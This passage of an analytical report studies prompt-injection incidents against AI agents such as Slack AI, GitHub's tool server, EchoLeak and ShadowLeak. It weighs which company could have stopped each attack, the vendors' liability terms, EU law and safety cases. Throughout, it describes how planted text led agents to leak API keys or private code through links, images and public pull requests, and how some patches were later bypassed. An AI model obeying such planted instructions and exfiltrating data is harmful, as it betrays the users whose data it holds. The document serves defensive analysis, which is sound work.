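It would also help to know whether CVEs change what customers do. According to SC Media, Novee found more than 100 public repositories with configurations like the ones it had attacked. Researchers could use those repositories' histories to count how many changed their settings after Guan's April post, which came without CVEs, and how many did after the August findings. The comparison would be rough, because the flaws differed and the August findings may have had more publicity. If hardly any changed their settings either time, CVEs would be less useful to customers than The Next Web supposes.

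Bounty programmes hold the most useful evidence, and most of it is private. Guan got his Copilot report reopened because he found the relevant filter in GitHub's code and argued his case. Nobody outside GitHub knows how many similar reports stayed closed as "Informative" because the researcher gave up. If the companies published their rejected reports of prompt injection, with the reasons and any later product changes, outsiders could check whether companies usually use "known limitation" for flaws they can't fix or for flaws they haven't fixed yet.

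## Which party could have stopped each attack, and whether the fixes held

A company can accept that a flaw is a vulnerability and still think another company should fix it. In these disputes, people tend to look at where the flaw began, who could have stopped the attack, or who could have stopped it at the lowest cost. With an ordinary bug, the company that wrote the faulty code usually meets all three criteria. With prompt injection, different companies often meet them, because the weakness is in the model but several other parties can interrupt the attack.

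The best reason to assign responsibility by where the flaw originated is that it gives model providers an incentive to reduce the weakness in their models. If application makers always deal with the consequences, providers have less reason to do so, and every new application needs the same defences again. But applying this criterion leads to the same party in almost every case, and providers don't yet know how to remove the weakness. People also disagree about where the flaw begins. Guan blamed the way the agents were set up, which the agent deployer or the customer usually decides.

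### Changing one link at a time

A counterfactual test makes it easier to judge who could have stopped an attack. The test is to change only what one party controls in a successful attack and see whether the attack still succeeds. If it fails, that party could have stopped it alone. Negligence law uses a similar exercise. Guttel, writing on shared liability, describes an approach in which the plaintiff must name a precaution that the defendant didn't take and that would have been worth its cost.

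The Slack AI attack is a good test case because PromptArmor published every step. If Slack had displayed outside web addresses in AI answers as unclickable text, the model would still have put the victim's API key in the address, but the attack as staged would have failed. An attacker could have asked the victim to copy the address into a browser, which is a much more suspicious request. Slack would also have had to stop its own software from fetching the address to build a preview. Apps that post messages to Slack can already turn previews off, as Rehberger noted in a comment Willison passed on.

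Amazon stopped displaying links in Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant, after researchers found that the assistant could leak data, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). The drawback is that without clickable links, people who use AI search to find a supplier's manual or a shared document would have to copy addresses by hand.

Slack could also have removed any link that didn't appear word for word in a retrieved message. The stolen key was in a link the model had altered, so this would have stopped the theft with very little loss of usefulness. This filter wouldn't have stopped PromptArmor's phishing link, which the attacker could write out in full.

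Excluding public channels that the victim hadn't joined would have stopped the demonstrated attack too, because the attacker was the only member of the channel with the planted message. But it would have limited Slack AI much more. A new employee may want to know how another team solved a problem two years ago, and the answer is often in a channel they have never joined. The protection would also have been weaker, since an attacker could post the same text in a busy company-wide channel, where colleagues might notice it but could easily miss it.

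A more resistant model might have ignored the planted message, though nobody has published a test of this. PromptArmor had phrased the message partly as an answer to a question about the key, so it didn't look much like an attack. Even a more resistant model would only have made success less likely. The lowest attack success rate in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran was 0.5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent: a model that resists a message once will often resist it again. A model that is less likely to follow instructions in messages might also ignore legitimate ones, such as a team's note on how to format its weekly report, and it is hard to estimate how much less useful that would make it.

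The planted text was in a message, so narrowing the customer's file setting would have made no difference. The customer could have switched off AI search, but it would have lost a feature it was paying for.

The victim could also have stopped the attack, by not clicking or by keeping the key in a password manager. The test's main limitation is that it rarely singles out one party, because an attack that needs several steps fails if anyone blocks one of them. It can still rule out a party whose change would have made no difference.

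### Six cases compared

The table lists a party as able to stop an attack alone if a change to its own product or settings would have defeated the attack as carried out. It leaves out better models, because they would only have made an attack less likely to succeed, and the possibility that victims could have been more suspicious.

| Case | Who could have stopped it alone | Who acted | Ground for declining | What remained open |
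|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Slack | Slack, on the day of publication | Slack at first called the search "intended behavior" | Slack didn't say what it changed, and no public retest exists |
| GitHub tool server | GitHub, by asking before public writes; the user, with a narrower token | GitHub, in August and December 2025 | None on record, though Invariant said GitHub couldn't fix it alone | By default, a stranger's plain-English issue still reaches the model |
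| ChatGPT image leak | OpenAI | OpenAI, about eight months after the report | "Won't fix" at first, with no published reason | Short pieces of text still leaked, and the iPhone app had no check |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | Microsoft | Nobody declined | SearchLeak used another forwarding service on the allowlist |
| Cline | Cline, by removing the agent's shell or the release job's cache | Cline, after publication | None given; Cline didn't answer the reports | An exposed token stayed active and someone used it |
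| Comment and Control | Anthropic, Google and GitHub, each for its own agent; customers, by keeping strangers' text away | Anthropic and Google, in part | Anthropic said the tool wasn't hardened against injection; GitHub cited an "architectural limitation" | Similar commands still worked on Anthropic's tool, and GitHub described no specific fix |

These companies changed the software or settings around the model to repair the flaws. None reported retraining the model, even those that had made it. Slack kept its patch secret, but it could not have retrained its model.

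The company that acted often controlled the route by which data could leave. OpenAI began checking image addresses, and GitHub scanned what agents tried to write in public repositories. Other changes dealt with incoming text. Cline removed the jobs that let strangers' text reach its agent, and GitHub's lockdown mode also works on the incoming side. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak included removing images and the less common type of link from incoming outside content. The patches also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot, though it might then miss relevant mail. Each of these companies could change its own part of the system without asking anyone else.

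Publicity seems to have sped up the fixes. Cline ignored Khan for 39 days, then removed the vulnerable jobs within half an hour of his post. Slack issued its patch on the day PromptArmor published. OpenAI's first image check appeared a day after Rehberger's live demonstration, although work on it may have started earlier.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the public knew about it, and OpenAI did much the same with an attack called ShadowLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it found. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, with no known victims.

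### Repaired cases and closed classes

When a company announces a fix, it has often shown only that the text the researchers planted no longer works. Customers may assume that the whole type of attack has been stopped, but an attacker might still achieve the same kind of theft with different text.

- Repaired case: the attack fails with x₀.
- Closed class: the attack fails with every x in X.

In February 2024, according to *Trust No AI*, a researcher found that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and use invisible characters to hide what it found in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed this in July. By January 2025, Aim's researchers had got Copilot to write data into links again by using a notation that Microsoft's filter didn't recognise. Another attack, SearchLeak, followed in 2026. Each fix may have held against the attack that prompted it, but an attacker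 could still make Copilot put private data in an outgoing URL.

A perfect block on outside images would have made this kind of theft less likely but not impossible. Reddy and Gujral explain that the EchoLeak email could also have produced an ordinary link that sent out the data when the user clicked it.

Some companies have come closer to stopping a whole class of attack by removing a feature. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat, and Amazon Q no longer displays working links. As long as the software enforces these rules, no wording can get around them. But each company closed only one route in one product, and customers lost something useful. Restricting the image route in ChatGPT didn't help with ShadowLeak, because the request came from OpenAI's own servers, not the user's browser.

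### The cheapest party to stop it

The cost criterion comes from the economic analysis of accident law. In 1970, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, should bear the loss. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the usual reasons for this approach. It encourages someone to prevent the accident and spares everyone else from paying for unnecessary precautions.

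Precautions can make an agent less useful as well as require engineering work. Counting both, Slack could have prevented the attack in its own case with the least burden, because it could have removed altered links without giving up the combined search. The same was true of Cline in the release incident, where revoking one token would have protected everyone who installed the release. The security researcher Henrik Plate also had good advice for people who install packages, telling The Hacker News that they should notice when a release suddenly lacks its usual proof of origin.

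The GitHub case is harder because the fix restricts some customers more than others. By December 2025, GitHub (2025) let users of its tool server choose individual tools and combine them with a read-only mode. A user who only wants summaries of bug reports would lose nothing in read-only mode, and the agent could no longer publish that user's salary in a pull request. A maintainer who wants the agent to propose changes would lose most of the benefit. GitHub doesn't know which kind of customer it has, and the customer may be unaware of the danger.

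In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) used a variant of Calabresi's idea. They looked for the party best suited to weigh the costs and benefits, who isn't always the party best suited to act on the result. Because GitHub knows more about the attacks and the customer knows more about the work, this test favours a cautious, clearly explained default that the customer can change for a particular job.

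The harm is also difficult to estimate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. If experts differ this much over a well-documented flaw, companies will often disagree about which precautions are worth the cost.

### When several parties have to act

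Dividing responsibility among everyone can weaken each party's reason to act. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa model two strangers, either of whom can prevent an accident that causes harm h. Each knows the cost of their own precaution but not the other's. Suppose each cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and h, and the parties split any loss equally.

Let t be the highest cost, as a fraction of h, at which a party will still take the precaution. A party that does nothing pays half the harm, but only if the other party also does nothing, which happens with probability 1 − t. It will therefore take the precaution only up to the point where:

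t = ½(1 − t), which gives t = ⅓.

Each party acts only if its precaution costs less than a third of the harm, h. The probability that neither acts is (⅔)², or about 44%, and the expected total cost of precautions and accidents is 5h/9. If everyone knows in advance that one party will bear the whole loss, that party always acts and the expected total falls to h/2. In this example, no other fixed pair of thresholds gives a lower total, and the total is the same whichever party bears the loss.

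Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa argue that parties also take too little care under a rule that makes the party that could have prevented the harm at lower cost pay for all of it, if they can't tell beforehand which party that is. Their formula treats two events as independent, although both depend on the other party's cost. Correcting this removes the shortfall in the example above. The result for an equal split doesn't have this problem, and it gives some reason to be wary of "shared responsibility" that doesn't say who must do what.

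Slack has contracts with its customers and suppliers, so they can discuss who will take which precaution. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa expect parties to a contract to learn each other's costs, and mostly exclude such cases from their analysis. But GitHub may have no contract with the maker of an email tool that a customer connects to the same agent.

The model also assumes that one precaution is enough, which sometimes isn't true with agents. If private code could leave through that email tool, GitHub's privacy labels could prevent the leak only if the agent's software checked them. Both companies have to act, so looking for one cheapest avoider doesn't work here.

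*FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, divides the work similarly. The Forum asks model developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection and to help other companies with safeguards further down the chain. It suggests that deployers isolate agents, limit their access, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs. This division is sensible, but it would be more useful if companies also agreed on details such as who attaches a privacy label and who must enforce it.

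Guttel finds that when several parties could each be negligent, the usual legal test can lead them to take too much care if precautions have fixed costs. With agents, the model provider, the application developer and the tool vendor might each add an approval prompt, and the user might soon stop reading any of them.

Customers also control how much they use an agent. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) distinguish how carefully people do something risky from how much they do it, as with driving carefully and driving less. They find that in some accidents where nobody was careless, sharing the loss can be best. The vendor may be best placed to make its email connector safer, but only the customer can avoid the risk by deciding that an agent doesn't need to read email at all.

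Companies sometimes take on security work outside their own products when they would otherwise bear the loss. Zeltser, a security practitioner, writes that liability has on four occasions pushed banks towards securing customers' devices, with measures such as recognising a customer's browser or typing rhythm. He expects software vendors to face similar pressure over customers' agents. The comparison is reasonable, but banks were responding to specific threats, losses and legal action. Most companies in the prompt injection cases have faced only demonstrations of attacks, which may be why publicity seems to have mattered so much.

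### Data that could decide between the criteria

Better records could show which criterion for assigning blame would prevent more attacks, though no data can settle a moral disagreement about blame. Investigators would need the planted text, the model version, the customer's permissions and approval settings, every tool call, and the request that carried the data out. They could then change the part of the attack chain that one party controls and replay the attack, first with the original text and then with attackers free to rewrite it. The second test matters more because it shows whether the change stops that class of attack or only the original one.

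If better models stopped most rewritten attacks across many products, there would be a strong case for holding model providers responsible, since the weakness begins with them and they could stop it. If changes to the surrounding software stopped the attacks with almost any model, the deployer would be better placed to prevent them. If attacks survived each change made alone but failed when two companies acted together, it would be a mistake to look for one responsible party.

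To judge the drawbacks of each protection, researchers would need to know how often it interferes with ordinary work. GitHub could publish how many users turn lockdown mode on, how many turn it off again, and how often it hides a bug report they wanted. Slack could measure how many useful answers depend on channels the user hasn't joined. At present, each company can call a precaution too disruptive without showing how much it would disrupt users' work.

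Different companies also hold different parts of the evidence. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request, so it might not have appeared in any of the customer's security logs. The customer could find the malicious email and OpenAI could find the request, but they would have to combine their records to establish what an attacker had taken.

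## What contracts and law say about the loss

The party that could have stopped an attack may not be the one that pays for the damage. Invariant's demonstration against GitHub's tool server caused no losses, so suppose the same attack hit a small software firm. An employee asks Claude about open issues, and an issue planted by a stranger leads Claude to copy client records from a private repository into a public pull request. The firm pays investigators, replaces its passwords and loses a contract.

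The stranger is the obvious person to sue but may be anonymous or have no money. In that case, the firm would turn to GitHub and Anthropic, whose standard terms offer it very little, though a large customer may have negotiated better ones. The versions of the terms cited below are all later than the May 2025 demonstration, so they would apply to an attack today.

### The tool server's licence

GitHub publishes the tool server under the MIT licence, as last checked for this report in version 1.4.0 of 17 June 2026. Anyone may use, change or sell the software without paying a licence fee if they keep the copyright notice. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* offers the software "as is" and provides that its authors and copyright holders will not be "liable for any claim, damages or other liability". This disclaimer protects both GitHub and outside programmers who contributed code.

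The licence governs the copy that a firm runs itself, which GitHub released as a public preview on 4 April 2025 (GitHub, 2025). GitHub didn't announce the hosted version until 12 June (GitHub, 2025), so Invariant's demonstration in May almost certainly used the local copy.

A firm that runs its own copy of the server also has to accept GitHub's terms of service, because the server still contacts GitHub to read issues and write pull requests. The terms cover that traffic even when it comes through another company's product.

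### GitHub's terms

GitHub's current terms took effect on 27 April 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the previous version to 16 November 2020, so that version probably applied during the demonstration.

Under GitHub's current terms, users are responsible for "activity that occurs under your Account". The agent used the employee's access token, so GitHub could argue that the pull request was the firm's own act. The firm's best reply is that GitHub promises, in the section on private repositories, to protect their contents from "unauthorized use, access, or disclosure" with at least reasonable care. Nobody at the firm meant to publish the records, and GitHub's software carried them from a private repository to a public one.

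GitHub could answer that users control access to their private repositories and that the firm gave the agent a token covering both. As in the Slack case, the disagreement is over whether the user or the attacker gave the command, and the terms don't resolve it.

Even if the firm won that argument, it couldn't recover much. GitHub's terms exclude lost profits, lost data and "incidental, indirect, special, consequential or exemplary damages", so the firm couldn't recover the value of the lost contract. But the terms don't exclude direct damages or cap damages at a dollar amount, so the firm might recover the investigators' fees if it could show that they were a direct loss. A plain-language summary above the clause suggests that GitHub is never liable for damages, but these summaries aren't binding under the terms.

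Under another clause, users who have a dispute with other users release GitHub from all claims connected with the dispute. The stranger needed a GitHub account to file the issue, so GitHub could argue that the stranger was also a user and that the firm had given up its entire claim. Users also agree to cover GitHub's costs in lawsuits over their use of the service. If a client whose records leaked sued GitHub, GitHub could try to make the firm cover those costs.

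GitHub promises even less for previews, and the tool server was a preview in May 2025. Previews don't get the same security measures and auditing as the main service, and their use is "at your own risk". If the employee had used GitHub's Copilot as the agent, the firm would also have been responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use".

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, cover individuals who use Claude's apps. They define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, based on the user's inputs, and make the user responsible for "all Actions". A user could object that the pull request was based on a stranger's issue, not on anything the user had typed. Anthropic would reply that the user asked Claude to read the issues. The terms also put the risk of using outside integrations, which would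 include GitHub's tool server, on the user.

Anthropic's terms exclude all damages, even direct ones, as far as the law allows. They also limit its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months. Someone who paid $20 a month could get at most $120, however much the leak cost them. Anthropic acknowledges in the terms that some jurisdictions don't allow such exclusions.

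Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* would apply to the firm in the example. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, the version in force in October 2026 was dated 17 June 2025. Customers must judge whether outputs suit their purposes, "including where human review is appropriate", and Anthropic says it is not responsible for third-party features. But it promises to take reasonable care of customers' confidential information, which includes whatever they submit to Claude. The firm could argue that Anthropic broke this promise when Claude published the records.

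The limit on liability applies to that promise too. The limit excludes lost business and data, and caps other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the firm paid Anthropic $30,000 in those 12 months, lost a contract worth $250,000 and spent $150,000 on investigators and lawyers. It could recover at most $30,000 of that $400,000 loss from Anthropic. If the attack involved a beta service, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, as published in November 2026, would reduce the maximum to $1,000.

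| Terms | Version | Losses excluded | Limit on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | With tool server 1.4.0, 17 June 2026 | All | Nothing left to limit |
| GitHub's terms | 27 April 2026 | Lost profits and data, indirect losses | No figure |
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | All, as far as the law allows | The greater of $100 and six months' payments |
| Anthropic, commercial | 17 June 2025 | Lost business and data, indirect losses | 12 months' fees |
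| Anthropic, beta services | As published in November 2026 | As in the commercial terms | The lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees |

The firm could owe Anthropic much more. Commercial customers must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data they provided, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply to this duty. If a client sued Anthropic over the leak, the firm might have to pay the whole judgment, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach or violation of the law. Anthropic gives customers a similar unlimited promise, but only for intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't cover a client's claim against the firm over leaked records.

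If the firm and Anthropic couldn't settle their dispute within 45 days, either could take it to binding arbitration. Arbitrators' decisions usually stay private, so a company could pay for a prompt injection loss without a public ruling that others could rely on.

### What the firm owes its clients

The people whose records leaked never agreed to these terms. If the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies, the firm would normally count as the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A controller must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. They can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the firm's contracts with GitHub and Anthropic don't limit what it owes them.

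The firm could therefore owe its clients the full amount but recover only a fraction of it from its suppliers. The details leaked in Invariant's demonstration were the user's own, so there would have been nobody else to notify.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected software and hardware. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, says the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the full product rules take effect.

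*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Skadden, explains that manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security to the authorities. They must send a first report within 24 hours of learning of the vulnerability or incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. These duties apply to free products and to products released before the Act.

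Invariant's demonstration would probably not have required a report, since no real user lost anything. The attack on the firm might require one, even if GitHub argued, as Invariant did, that the server's code had no flaw. An incident counts as severe if it harms a product's ability to protect important data, so GitHub might have to report the leak without accepting that prompt injection was a vulnerability in its server.

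The reporting duties don't determine who pays for the loss. They don't strictly require a fix either, although from 11 December 2027 manufacturers will have to address security risks through updates. The authorities usually keep reports private, but they can warn users themselves if a manufacturer is too slow. A warning would at least help customers who might otherwise never hear of an attack.

The Act's scope is hard to apply to agents. The definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance* covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. Claude Desktop fits this definition well, because users install it and it can't answer them without the model on Anthropic's servers. A model that another company accesses over the network is harder to classify, since it may not be part of any product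 that Anthropic sells. GitHub's hosted tool server is similarly hard to classify when a customer connects it to someone else's application.

Open-source software comes under the Act only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. GitHub gives its tool server away alongside a paid service, so there's a decent argument that it qualifies. Organisations that support open-source projects without being their manufacturers have separate duties. *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, published by ENISA, the EU agency that runs the reporting website, says these organisations will use the site only "once applicable".

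The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It covers open-source software, among other subjects, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but regulators will probably use it as their reference point, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Werry and colleagues say the guidance narrows the range of back-end systems that companies have to consider.

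### Defective products and high-risk AI

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over a network. A manufacturer can't contract out of its liability or reduce what it owes a victim because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the harm.

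Even so, the directive would do little for the firm, because only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. A leak leaves the original data intact, so someone whose salary became public would have no claim unless the leak caused a medically recognised psychological injury. A person would have a much better case if their agent followed a planted instruction to delete their family photographs and they could show that the product was defective.

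Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the companies that supply the system's parts to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. It doesn't require them to agree on who pays for a loss. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. An assistant that reads bug reports would not normally be high-risk.

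| | Cyber Resilience Act reporting | Product Liability Directive | AI Act, Article 25 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's hosted tool server | If it forms part of a product GitHub is responsible for | Yes, for individuals' covered losses | Only in a high-risk system |
| The free tool server | Probably, if GitHub supplies it commercially | On the same condition | Exempt as an open-source tool |
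| Claude over the network | Yes as part of Claude Desktop, less clear on its own | Yes, for individuals' covered losses | Only in a high-risk system |

### Whether contracts should decide

Contracts that leave most of the loss with the customer have advantages. A customer knows whether its agent can reach a hobby project or client records, and can limit the token's permissions, keep approvals on or buy insurance. A company charging $20 a month can't accept unlimited liability for data it knows nothing about without charging everyone more. Programmers would also release less free code if any user could sue them. Clear terms also avoid the uncertainty in Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model, because the customer knows in advance that it will bear nearly all the loss.

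The customer bears nearly all the loss, whatever the cause. That seems tolerable in the GitHub example, where a narrower token would have stopped the attack. Similar terms would be much harder to defend after an attack like EchoLeak, which got past Microsoft's own filters. Few small customers can negotiate their terms, and the clients whose records leaked had no chance to. A vendor that owes at most a year's fees also has less financial reason to build a safer default.

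Contracts are a reasonable way to divide losses between businesses when the customer has turned off a working safeguard, but a poor way when the vendor promised a safeguard that failed. Bounty programmes already make roughly this distinction when they decide which reports to accept. Contracts could do the same by raising the limit on a vendor's liability when its own protection fails.

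## The security claim that no party makes for the whole chain

A firm that wants to connect an agent to its GitHub account can look up what GitHub's server filters, how often Anthropic's model resisted attacks in tests, and how little either company would pay after a leak. But it has to work out for itself whether a stranger could get its private code. In nuclear power, aviation and other industries where failures can kill people, companies answer this kind of question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

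### How engineers build a safety case

Engineers divide a top claim about the whole system into supporting claims until they reach ones they can test or inspect. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They criticise one AI safety case for putting evidence under a claim with no argument to connect the two. An attack success rate from a benchmark is only evidence, and someone would still have to explain why it applies to a particular firm's repositories.

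Feakins and colleagues also complain that people writing safety cases for AI concentrate on the moment of release. Aircraft makers argue that a plane is safe because of engineering decisions they made throughout its development, with test flights as only part of the support, and they keep the case up to date until they retire the aircraft. This standard is demanding for agents because a model or tool can change without the customer doing anything. Safety cases have also developed mostly apart from security cases, which matters here because an attacker, unlike an accidental hazard such as a bird strike, looks for the weakest part of the safety argument.

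When several companies supply a system, each can make claims about its own part. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of a fleet of transport robots. A supplier makes a claim about its component, the manufacturer claims that the fleet is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the company operating the fleet makes the same claim for its actual use. The manufacturer can build on its suppliers' assurance cases, but it has to check that each supplier's guarantees meet the requirements of the other parts.

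McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, propose organising this with "contracts", an idea from computer science. Here a contract isn't a legal agreement. It is a statement that a component will deliver a guarantee G as long as an assumption A holds:

A ⇒ G

The separate contracts support a claim about the whole system only if their guarantees together imply that claim and, for every assumption, another party guarantees it or someone has checked it. If either condition fails, the contracts don't support the claim, even if every company has told the truth about its own part.

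### An argument for the GitHub chain

Suppose a programmer uses Claude Desktop with GitHub's tool server, as in Invariant's Pacman demonstration. The customer would want to know that no outsider's text can make its private code readable to outsiders through the agent. Five supporting claims could help to establish this:

- F: the server keeps outsiders' text away from the model.
- M: the model doesn't follow instructions in outsiders' text.
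- C: Claude Desktop asks before every call that could read or publish private code, and shows enough detail to judge it.
- U: the user reads these requests and refuses the harmful ones.
- S: the access token doesn't reach the private code.

If GitHub's server is the only way for text to enter and for code to leave, the top claim T follows from:

F or M or (C and U) or S ⇒ T

One perfect safeguard would therefore be enough. The confirmation step and the user's attention count as one safeguard, because the step can work only if the user reads the request.

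| Supporting claim | Who holds the evidence | What is public | Assumption passed to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, filtering | GitHub | The rule for whose text gets through, and an advisory about a bug in the filter | The customer turns the filter on, and trusted contributors don't pass on strangers' text |
| M, resistance | Anthropic | Attack success rates on benchmarks | The customer's tools and attackers resemble those in the tests |
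| C, confirmation | Anthropic | A spokesperson's statement that tools run unprompted only if the user allows it | The user reads each request |
| U, attention | The customer | Usually nothing | The request gives the user enough information to spot an attack |
| S, token | The customer, which chooses the limits, and GitHub, which enforces them | GitHub's documentation of token permissions | The agent has no other way to reach the code |

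GitHub makes the customer the most definite promise, through a filter called lockdown mode, but the promise holds only while the filter is on. In its guide for automated workflows, GitHub recommends that people working in public repositories set the filter explicitly on or off. If it is on and no suitable token is configured, the job fails, which is safer than running without it. Public dashboards are among the jobs that may run with the filter off, but a dashboard job reads everybody's activity and publishes reports, so it is safe only if it can't also read private code. Even with the filter on, a trusted contributor might paste a stranger's bug report into a new issue, and the model would then receive it as trusted text.

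Anthropic's evidence that Opus 5 resists prompt injection is good by industry standards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the model's system card, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. However, these measurements are not contractual promises.

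A less obvious weakness of the confirmation step is that it may show the user that Claude is about to open a private repository, but not that a stranger's issue prompted the action. Shaikh and Montaruli write that a similar feature in the framework Agno "verifies the action, not its provenance". The user relies on Anthropic to make an attack visible and Anthropic relies on the user to notice it, but neither has promised to do so.

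Only the customer can find out how attentive its staff are. It could plant harmless instructions in its own public issues and count how often staff approve the resulting requests. Until it does, the claim about attention has little support, especially since Invariant reported that many users choose "Always Allow".

The token's limit is the easiest part of the argument to establish. A customer can confirm in the token's settings that it covers only the public repository, without predicting how people or software will behave. If GitHub enforces that limit, no text in an issue can make its server release private code. But programmers often keep copies of private code on their own computers, where another Claude Desktop extension might read them. GitHub makes no promise about those extensions, and their makers may know nothing about the customer's GitHub account.

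A customer who needs an agent to work on public and private code together can't use this argument. That customer has to rely on the filter, the model, or a user who reads every request, and each depends on an assumption that no other party has agreed to uphold.

### An attempt to build on someone else's case

A trial of a similar problem suggests how hard this would be. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented a company called RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people. The company wanted its programmers to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The trial mainly studied scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, rather than prompt injection. But RobotCorp was in much the same position as a GitHub customer, because it had to argue that a system was safe when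 someone else had made the model.

Unlike GitHub's customers, RobotCorp also had a published safety case to consult, which Google DeepMind had written about scheming for its own model, but the team found that it couldn't rely on that case. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google and depended on Google's oversight, which customers don't receive with the model. The claim also concerned "severe harm", which the team took to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Some objections to DeepMind's argument also remained unanswered.

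In an earlier review led by Barrett, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. Prompt injection results can mislead customers through the same ambiguity. Anthropic's zero for Opus 5 in browser tests was measured with safeguards that another company's product might not have.

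The team eventually changed the decision from whether RobotCorp should approve the agent to whether it should invest in more controls and evidence. Four people with backgrounds including safety engineering and autonomous vehicles had worked on the case for 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They hadn't yet gathered evidence for the new controls. RobotCorp was fictional, so a real company might have got further, but few small software firms could spare that much expert time.

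*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) excluded companies that build products on other firms' models from the developers it addressed. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September 2026 when it published guidelines for one stage of training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November it had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves to the next stage, with possible scrutiny by an internal advisory group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is progress, but a review of OpenAI's model and safeguards can't establish what happens when a customer adds GitHub's server and a token with broad access.

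### What a 1% success rate does and doesn't tell a customer

Because none of the safeguards except a narrow token is close to perfect, a customer might want to replace "no outsider's text can" with a probability. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that a planted instruction succeeds 1% of the time each time an agent reads one, and that each exposure is independent of the others. The probability of at least one success in 100 exposures is:

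1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same caution applies here as to the estimate for repeated attacks on Slack AI, because real exposures are unlikely to be independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark for an older model, which can be compared with what independence would predict:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if attempts were independent |
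|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured 63% matches the hypothetical figure only by coincidence, since the measured rate for a single attempt is much higher than the hypothetical one. The gap between 63% and 99.2% is what one would expect if some tasks are easy to attack and almost every attack on the others fails.

A customer who knows only the 1% rate cannot tell how likely an attack is to succeed over 100 exposures. An attacker might have 100 planted texts, one that always works and 99 that never do. If the attacker picks one at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of success is 1%. If the attacker sends each text once, in random order, success is certain. Each exposure has a 1% chance of success in both cases. Real attackers can also learn from failures, which would raise the overall chance.

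A benchmark rate also isn't the rate at which customers lose data. In a benchmark, every test contains an attack, whereas most GitHub issues are harmless. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 issues and comments by outsiders in a year, one in 1,000 is hostile, and 1% of the hostile ones succeed. The expected number of leaks is:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year

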